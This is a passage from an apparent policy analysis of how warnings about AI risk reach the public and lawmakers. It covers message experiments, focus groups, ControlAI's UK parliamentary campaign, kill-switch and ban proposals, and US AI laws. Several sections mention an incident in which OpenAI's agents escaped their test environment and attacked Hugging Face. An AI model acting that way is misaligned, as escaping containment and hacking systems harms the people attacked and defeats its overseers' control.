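Campaigners also want to know which danger to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used best-worst choice, which researchers also call maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw 15 screens with four randomly selected messages and picked the best and the worst one on each screen. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each participant saw each message about 3.3 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

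(times chosen best − times chosen worst)/times shown

A message that people always chose as best would score 1, and one they chose equally often as best and worst would score 0. This method prevents people from giving every message top marks, and it is easier than ranking 18 messages at once.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so their success didn't depend much on the wording. One unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health, while the other two scored about zero. Three messages cover only a little of what a campaigner could say about extinction, so a better-written one might have done better.

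A best-worst score is also purely relative, so the lowest-scoring of the 18 messages might still move people to act, and the highest-scoring might not. Without a control group, the test couldn't show whether any of them would. People chose the most compelling of four messages, which is not evidence that they would act on it.

Jobs was the winning theme, but participants in their focus groups rarely connected the risk to politics, even though they cared a great deal about it. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In the terms of Witte's model, they had a remedy they could carry out, but it wasn't political. A message about jobs could therefore lead someone to take a programming course rather than contact a legislator. A campaigner who wants political action would probably have to add a specific demand and a reason to think it would help.

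### Whether fear of death is the reason

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages do badly partly because people avoid reminders of death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. On this account, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would make people cling to the belief that life will go on as normal. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

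Evidence from other subjects gives little support to the idea that people avoid messages that remind them of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 studies of fear appeals, 89 of which mentioned death, and tested three predictions from terror management theory about when mentioning death should make an appeal more or less effective. The studies supported none of them. The predictions concerned specifics such as delayed effects and behaviour that boosts self-esteem, so their failure doesn't rule out the broader idea. But the analysis also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which would be surprising if mentioning death generally made people reject a message.

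The message test results also don't fit well with the explanation that thoughts of death put people off. The theme of weapons of mass destruction involves death on a huge scale, but it outscored inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about children were among the most successful, even though focus group participants associated the subject with teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

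Two other explanations in the paper seem more plausible. One is that people engage more easily with a danger they can relate to their own lives. The other is that they judge a danger as more likely when examples come easily to mind. A parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has seen an AI system take over the world. The paper also argues that people underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts of very rapid AI progress unrealistic. That could make extinction seem remote, but a choice among 18 short messages doesn't test whether it does.

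Google search data are consistent with the idea that examples matter. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained few. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. Searching for a topic is a small but real action. However, news coverage of a death could have increased both kinds of search without one causing the other, and the researchers warn that search data are volatile.

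Researchers could test directly whether thoughts of death keep people from acting by comparing two messages about the same escaped AI system. In one, the system kills most people, and in the other it takes permanent control of governments but leaves everyone alive. If thoughts of death do keep people from acting, the second message should lead to more action, provided readers find both equally believable.

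### A real incident in focus groups

The research firm Engagious tried to make catastrophe more believable, evidently to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants. It also doesn't name a client, so readers can't tell who commissioned the groups or what stake they had in the result.

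In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

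The second script went through four stages:

1. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
2. It then told the story of the Hugging Face attack.
3. It went on to future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. It ended with specific measures, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and an off switch.

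Engagious concludes that the real incident had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering. This suggests that campaigners can talk about both present harms and extinction. The order of the script also matches the theory of fear appeals, with the threat first and the remedies after it.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The second script also acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could explain the different result, as could differences in who took part or what they said to each other. A controlled test would randomly assign half of a large sample to the script with the Hugging Face story and the other half to the same script without it.

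In the first round, participants supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Campaigners who only want approval for these proposals may therefore not need to frighten anyone. Fear could still affect whether people act in support of them, which the study didn't measure.

The participants' doubts were often about whether regulation would work. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that rules in the United States wouldn't restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals thought companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" More vivid descriptions of the danger wouldn't address any of these objections.

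### What people did after climate messages

Climate researchers have measured action more often, and they have found a similar gap between concern and action. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) cites survey data in which 28% of registered American voters said they would be willing to contact officials about climate change, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year. When the researchers asked 500 young adults why they hadn't pushed for policy change, the most common answer was that it would make no difference.

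Page and colleagues therefore tried to change that belief. Their experiment included almost 5,900 Americans who thought humans were causing climate change but didn't know that the government had recently made substantial progress on it. Two-thirds watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Half of those people then watched a five-minute animated film, which the researchers had made for about $11,000.

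In the film, a young woman named Annie loses her dog, Gilbert, in a heatwave. She is angry and hopeless until she meets an old man who is organising a climate march. Annie recruits people for it, thousands turn up to march for Gilbert, and national television broadcasts an interview with her. The march becomes part of a movement that finally makes the government pass a climate law.

Learning about the real law raised people's belief that the government responds to citizens by just 0.07 standard deviations and had no effect on what they did. The film raised that belief by a further 0.5. Its effects on action varied:

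| Action | Without the film | Effect of the film |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link to a map of climate marches | About 8% | Up 4.3 percentage points, or 54% |
| Donating to a climate group from a possible $80 prize | $14.94 on average | Up $2.88, or 19% |
| Clicking through to a website for emailing Congress | 15% | No detectable change |
| Downloading a guide to contacting legislators | 21% | No detectable change |

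The 54% figure reflects a small absolute change, with roughly one more person in 23 clicking a link. Nobody checked whether those people went to a march. The donations involved real money, but only one participant would win the $80, so choosing to donate was unlikely to cost any given participant anything. The film didn't noticeably increase contact with Congress, the action most relevant to legislation. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 2.3 percentage points in clicks to the email website.

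Some effects lasted for at least a few days. One to four days later, 85% of participants took another survey, which the researchers had disguised as an unrelated study under a different name. People who had watched the film still gave 16% more to a climate group, which makes it less likely that they had just been trying to please the researchers.

The film made people sadder and angrier, but also more hopeful, more motivated and less anxious. When the researchers adjusted for motivation and for belief that the government is responsive, much of the effect on action disappeared. That suggests both mattered, although the researchers didn't vary them separately. No group watched only the sad part about the dog, so the experiment can't show how much fear or grief contributed.

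The film persuaded people that marches lead to laws by telling them an invented story, while information about an actual law barely changed their minds. The film was openly fictional, and protest may well influence governments, but a story can convince people that an action works whether or not it does. To use such a story honestly, a campaigner should have separate evidence that the recommended action helps.

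The sample limits what the experiment implies for AI. Participants already accepted that humans cause climate change, 59% were Democrats, and most were very worried. They already believed in the danger and needed only a reason to act. A similar film about AI might work on people who already fear losing control of it but have little effect on those who find that fear absurd.

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues also found a difference between easy and effortful action when they tested climate messages in 63 countries. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share information on social media, but did not lead them to do more of a tedious task that would get trees planted.

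### A sound test of messages about AI

Some work on AI has measured real action, including petitions in experiments by Battiston and colleagues and by Hoes and Gilardi. Neither paper settles whether an extinction warning gets more people to act than a warning about jobs, or whether adding a credible remedy helps.

A test of those questions could randomly assign people to five groups. One would read an unrelated text. Two would read about extinction, one with a remedy and one without, and two would read about job losses in the same way. The extinction and job-loss texts should offer the same remedy, perhaps independent audits, and recommend the same action. Otherwise, a message about jobs might lead more people to act only because the action it recommended was easier. Researchers should also write several versions of each message, so that one unusually good or bad text can't determine the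 result.

Suppose that 50% of people take some easy action, such as opening a page about an audit bill, after reading the unrelated text, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. The number of people they need in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]²/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.50, *p*₂ is 0.55 and *p* is their average, 0.525. The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. The formula gives about 1,565 people per group, or roughly 7,800 for all five. If 15% drop out before a follow-up survey, researchers need to start with about 1,840 per group. With 300 per group, as in Johanna's experiment, they could reliably detect a rise to about 61% but not one to 55%.

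Experiments need larger samples to detect effects on rarer actions. If 3% of people sign a petition without seeing a message, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group to detect a rise to 4%. That rise would be valuable to a campaign because it means a third more signatures, but most experiments on AI messages are far too small to detect it. Researchers with less money could test fewer messages or measure a more common action.

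The outcomes should cover the whole path from reading to acting, including the avoidance that the theory predicts:

| Outcome | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | How many people close the page early or decline to read more |
| Credibility | Ratings of how believable the message is |
| Efficacy | Estimates of a bill's chance of passing if 2% or 10% of Americans contact Congress |
| Policy preference | A choice between measures, with the costs of each |
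| Easy action | Clicks on a link to a public hearing, or signatures on a real petition |
| Costlier action | Messages sent to a representative, attendance at a meeting, or donations from money that participants have already received |
| Persistence | The same measures a month later, in a survey that looks unrelated |

The efficacy question comes from the climate experiment, where the film slightly raised people's estimates of how much extra public pressure would help. To measure messages to representatives, researchers could work with a campaign group that records what people send, as long as participants consent and the researchers keep participants' identities separate from their survey answers. Researchers should also choose one main outcome in advance, because testing four messages on seven outcomes would give them 28 chances of a false positive.

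## How lawmakers respond to warnings and evidence

Campaigners can also take their warnings straight to lawmakers. Lawmakers are a small audience, and they often respond in public by signing statements, proposing amendments or voting. A large American experiment tested messages about AI on lawmakers, but none warned of extinction. The main evidence on extinction warnings comes from a British campaign, which had no comparison group.

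### Emails to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment, run with an AI think tank, that emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI policy in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some, as a control, gave only the think tank's background. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted clicks on links to further resources, as well as webinar registrations and attendance.

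Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the control emails. These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices engaged with the control emails. A story would have raised a 5% rate to 6.7%, or one more office in about 60, and a 20% rate to 26.8%, or one more in about 15.

The difference between stories and expert information is probably due to chance. If 10% of the control offices engaged and each kind of email went to a third of the offices (about 2,430), the rates would be 13.4% for stories and 12.8% for expert information. The standard error would be about one percentage point, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical frame also did as well as the competition frame.

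Offices engaged more in states with more professional legislatures, which generally have more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. A campaigner might therefore do best with a well-staffed office that has never dealt with AI policy, though such offices were easier to find in 2021 than they are now.

The experiment shows that stories can get a legislative office to look at a subject, but clicking a link or attending a webinar doesn't mean a legislator supports a bill. An aide may have clicked the link, and a legislator can attend a webinar to argue against it. An ethical frame is also much milder than a claim that everyone might die, and the same office might find a story about extinction either urgent or absurd.

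### Whether public discussion reaches Congress

Campaigners who start with the public hope that lawmakers will notice what people are talking about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used models that test whether one group's messages help to predict another's later messages. In its simplest form, such a model is

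*L*ₜ = *α* + *βL*ₜ₋₁ + *γP*ₜ₋₁ + error

*L* is how much lawmakers tweet about AI, *P* is how much the public does, and *t* is the period. If *γ* is reliably above zero, public discussion predicts how much lawmakers tweet about AI next, even after accounting for how much they were already tweeting about it.

Public discussion of AI predicted congressional attention to AI in general. When Schiff analyzed the frames separately, public discussion predicted congressional attention only to AI's role in the economy, not to its ethical and social problems.

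About 28% of AI tweets by members of Congress used the ethics frame, compared with 5% of the public's, so lawmakers seem to have taken up ethics for reasons other than public pressure on Twitter. But that 28% was only 413 tweets over three years, or fewer than three a week, so a modest public influence would be hard to detect.

Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation. A product launch might prompt the public to tweet first and Congress a little later, without either group influencing the other. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside the field discussed superintelligence. If the pattern still holds, warnings about jobs are more likely to spread from the public to lawmakers than warnings about more abstract harms. People in the American message test also preferred messages about jobs.

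### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, argues that slowing AI down would do nothing about the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide ban would prevent it. ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. At that time, only one serving legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

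Most of the campaign's figures come from an assessment that the user lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI supplied data and had a chance to comment on a draft. The assessment discloses these ties and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money, so its figures are best treated as the campaign's own account.

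About three staff members did the parliamentary work. They contacted politicians who didn't know them and asked to meet, online or in person. They usually met one politician at a time, explained the risk of extinction and asked for a signature on a short public statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak about the issue and act on it in parliament.

The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

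That wording gave politicians several reasons to sign. The opening sentence accurately reports what other people have said. Someone worried about hostile states could sign because of the sentence on security, and a Labour MP because the party had promised such regulation. The statement doesn't mention a ban. The signatures therefore show that the word "extinction" did not put these politicians off, but not that it persuaded them.

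By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 32 from the devolved legislatures and 93 from Westminster. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had signed.

ControlAI's briefings may account for fewer of its campaign's 125 signatures than the headline figures suggest. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after theirs. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that rate would produce about 78 signatures. Roughly 45 must have come by other routes, and lgonza says that some politicians signed by email or before their meeting started.

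A rate of 48.5% is still high for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. But politicians who agree to discuss AI risk with strangers are probably more open to the argument than those who decline, so the same briefing might persuade far fewer of the rest. Recruitment may also have slowed. On 30 July, Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" supporters, and Sobel, the Labour MP who has led much of the campaign's work in the Commons, was still using that figure after the government changed in July. At the earlier pace of about eight a month, the total would have passed 145 by then. Either few people signed after May or supporters kept repeating an old number.

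ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to politicians. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced far more signatures per briefing than emails did per email. But the estimate counts only signatures that came from emails alone. An MP who had received 30 emails might have been more willing to accept a meeting, and the signature would then be credited to the briefing.

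ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by choosing at random whom to invite first. Suppose it listed 300 politicians, invited 150 immediately and waited six months to invite the rest. If 40% of those invited accepted and 48.5% of those who accepted signed, about 19% of the invited group would sign. If 3% of the waiting group signed in the same period, the effect would be 16 percentage points. Groups of 150 are large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

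The comparison has to include people who turned down the invitation, because those who accepted were already willing to listen. To test the message as well, staff could open half of the briefings with extinction and the other half with cyberattacks, and end them all with the same request. Votes would be a poor outcome to measure in Britain, where parties usually tell their MPs how to vote. MPs have more choice over which amendments they sign, what parliamentary questions they ask and what they say in speeches.

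The results so far come mostly from one country. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza credits those meetings with leading to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The Canadian work had no comparison group either.

### Debates in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, who secured the first, on 8 January, asked ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and feared they might have only about five years to act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary proceedings. In the second, on 29 January, Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI for its support and said that a second debate within a month showed that concern was growing (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

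Some peers closely repeated the campaign's demands. According to Westminster Brief, one asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban. Many politicians might have avoided such language a few years earlier.

A debate obliges the government to reply but not to act. On 3 February, Baroness Berger, a leading figure in the campaign, asked ministers when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong answered for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He said the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, was helping to assess the risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He accepted that the question was serious, but the work he cited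 was risk assessment rather than regulation.

Others besides ControlAI also influenced Parliament. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI and a writer whose book is about extinction, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The formal question for one Lords debate quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing on the question. Some peers would probably take a warning from MI5 more seriously than one from a campaign group.

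### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting important computer systems from attack. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life.

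An amendment supported by eleven MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, would require operators to install the equipment for a shutdown and practise using it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators could challenge a shutdown order in the High Court, and would have to take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment when the bill reached the Lords, so the Commons evidently hadn't added the power. He called his amendment a "vital safety net" for use as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

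The British government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports its argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. This is a strong objection to relying on a British switch to contain a system that runs in several countries. It is weaker against another use Miotti has in mind, stopping attackers from using data centres in Britain, which a minister could do without any foreign government's help.

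The wider bill was still before the Lords in early October. By then peers had proposed several other AI measures, including three amendments from Lord Tarassenko to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government was also resisting a proposal for a single regulator. Peers worried about AI could therefore support measures other than an emergency switch.

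### The superintelligence bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system, and commit the UK to seeking an international ban.

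The bill would classify a system as superintelligence if it could seriously damage the country's security because it could disable, displace or get around the human authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. This definition avoids arguments about how intelligent a machine is, but developers and regulators would have to judge a system's capabilities before anyone had built it. The restrictions on precursors are meant to deal with that problem.

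The definition also shows how the campaign's message changes when it is drafted as legislation. ControlAI warns politicians about extinction, but the bill refers to damage to national security, and the March amendment deals with emergencies. Ministers and courts are used to making decisions about both, whereas a court would find it much harder to decide whether a system might end humanity.

In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Seventy is a large number of supporters for such a drastic proposal. They sent the letter only two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack may have done as much as the briefings to persuade them to sign.

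On the day Sobel introduced his bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures targeted at national-security risks. A month later, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

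Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which is one introduced by an individual member rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general principles, for 13 November. The bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

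The Climate and Nature Bill had already shown that a bill can stall on this route even with many supporters. The campaign group Zero Hour had won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers for the bill, about twice as many supporters as ControlAI had in May. When it came up again after an unfinished debate, MPs shouted "Object", and the Commons postponed it to a date in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. A single objection is enough to postpone a bill when no time remains for debate.

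### The Big Ask

A better precedent for ControlAI is the Big Ask, a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth for a law requiring Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. It began in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition behind it. 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion of support.

After 18 months the government announced a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008 and was the first binding national climate law in the world.

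The assessment by lgonza and the co-author compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns, including these three:

| Campaign and start | Support from politicians | Time taken | Average per month | Staff on parliamentary work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 signed a statement | 16 months | 7.8 | About 3 | Debates and proposals, but no law by May 2026 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 246 supported a bill | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1–2 | The Commons postponed the bill |
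| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs supported a referendum on EU membership | About 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 | A referendum in 2016 |
| Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs signed a motion | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 | The Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI gained more supporters per staff member than the Big Ask, but the Big Ask gained more per month. The comparison is rough because the campaigns asked for different things. MPs risk very little by signing a parliamentary motion, but supporting a named policy can be awkward if their party opposes it. ControlAI's subject was also much less familiar. Most politicians already accepted climate change as a problem in 2005, although binding targets were new.

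The government adopted the Big Ask's proposal, whereas ControlAI has persuaded individual members to propose its measures but hasn't persuaded ministers to take over either the amendment or the ban. This difference is important because a government can find time for its own bills and tell its MPs to vote for them, so it can turn a popular demand into law much more easily than a backbench MP can.

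The number of people who wrote to MPs for The Big Ask was also about 20 times the number of emails for ControlAI's campaign. The assessment presents direct briefings as a way to avoid the difficulty of turning public support into commitments from politicians. Signatures do pose that difficulty, but letters from voters also show a government that acting might be popular and that refusing might lose it votes, which is harder to show in a private meeting with a backbencher. Friends of the Earth used both letters and briefings, and the Act alone can't show which mattered more, or whether the government would have legislated anyway.

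### Who reaches ministers

From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department then responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

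These counts, which lgonza and the co-author took from official disclosures, don't show that companies won weaker rules, or even asked for them, at each meeting. Ministers have to talk to companies about investment, public services and data centres. ControlAI also chose to focus on backbenchers, whose meetings the government doesn't publish. Still, a minister deciding whether a shutdown power is practical would have heard mostly from organisations that might have to implement it.

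On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human control. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. His proposals cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They don't include a ban on superintelligence.

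Burnham drew on a letter in which the AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. He had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He said there was evidence that AI was involved in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

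Burnham said the speed at which AI had become a prominent issue since July was "unbelievable", but that he didn't want to be alarmist and it was not "all doom". A government adviser, company heads and a real attack had all given him reasons to act that didn't depend on a campaign. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, before he took over, and its supporters had been raising the subject in Parliament for months. They may have made his warning easier to give, but he cited his own institute and the companies as his sources.

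## Whether public alarm in the United States has led to law

American politicians have answered warnings about AI with hearings, executive orders and more than a thousand bills. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding rules for the companies that build the most capable systems. Public alarm preceded all of these laws, but lobbying and real incidents did too, so the order of events alone can't show what caused the laws.

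### Congress and the White House

The federal government's first responses imposed few obligations. In 2023 senators questioned company heads at hearings, and President Biden obtained the voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender criticise. His executive order that October required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety-test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. He could do so without Congress because the order was not a statute.

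Republicans in Congress next sought to block state AI laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote left states free to regulate AI but created no federal rule. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.

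On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents and warnings, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The executives agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor each model during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
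2. An internal team makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It also has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signers left open whether to turn the steps into law later.

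Recent incidents probably influenced the accord's wording. The companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for Trump's part in the accord, because two weeks earlier he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Amodei signed the accord in the same month he called for a slowdown, but it doesn't limit the pace of development.

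On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Campaigners use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical system, but a federal press release may now use "super intelligence" for a chatbot on a government website. A voter who hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think the ban covers ordinary AI products, so pollsters will have to define the word before they ask about it.

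In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Their report is due around the start of February 2027.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these among others:

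- The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.
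- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu plans to promote, would oblige companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let people sue the companies behind AI agents over hacking.

The FRONTIER Act began with sponsors from both parties but may lose its bipartisan sponsorship. The original text would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

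An energy bill has moved further. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. Concern about household electricity bills is one likely reason for its progress. But the act would also change federal permitting, so some senators may have supported it for reasons unrelated to AI.

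### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer has to write and publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If something goes seriously wrong, the company has to tell the state. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules.

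| Law | Main requirements | Support and opposition | Risks that sponsors or officials cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publish safety protocols, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly | Serious dangers to health and safety from the most advanced models |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Publish and follow detailed safety plans, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Technology lobbyists opposed it and won changes | Bioweapons, automated crime and loss of control |
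| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Publish a risk framework, report incidents within 72 hours and pay for a yearly independent audit | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it; the House vote was unanimous and five senators voted no | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, a mass shooting and an attack on a water utility |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed 2026 | Set up a framework for independent assessments and a state register of AI auditors | The state Senate passed SB 813 by 31 to 7 | "Real threats to humanity" from powerful AI and agents |

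California's SB 53 gives companies and the public a way to report possible critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. State officials must also recommend updates to the law every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act secured a new enforcement office, which the state will fund through fees on developers. They also secured a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

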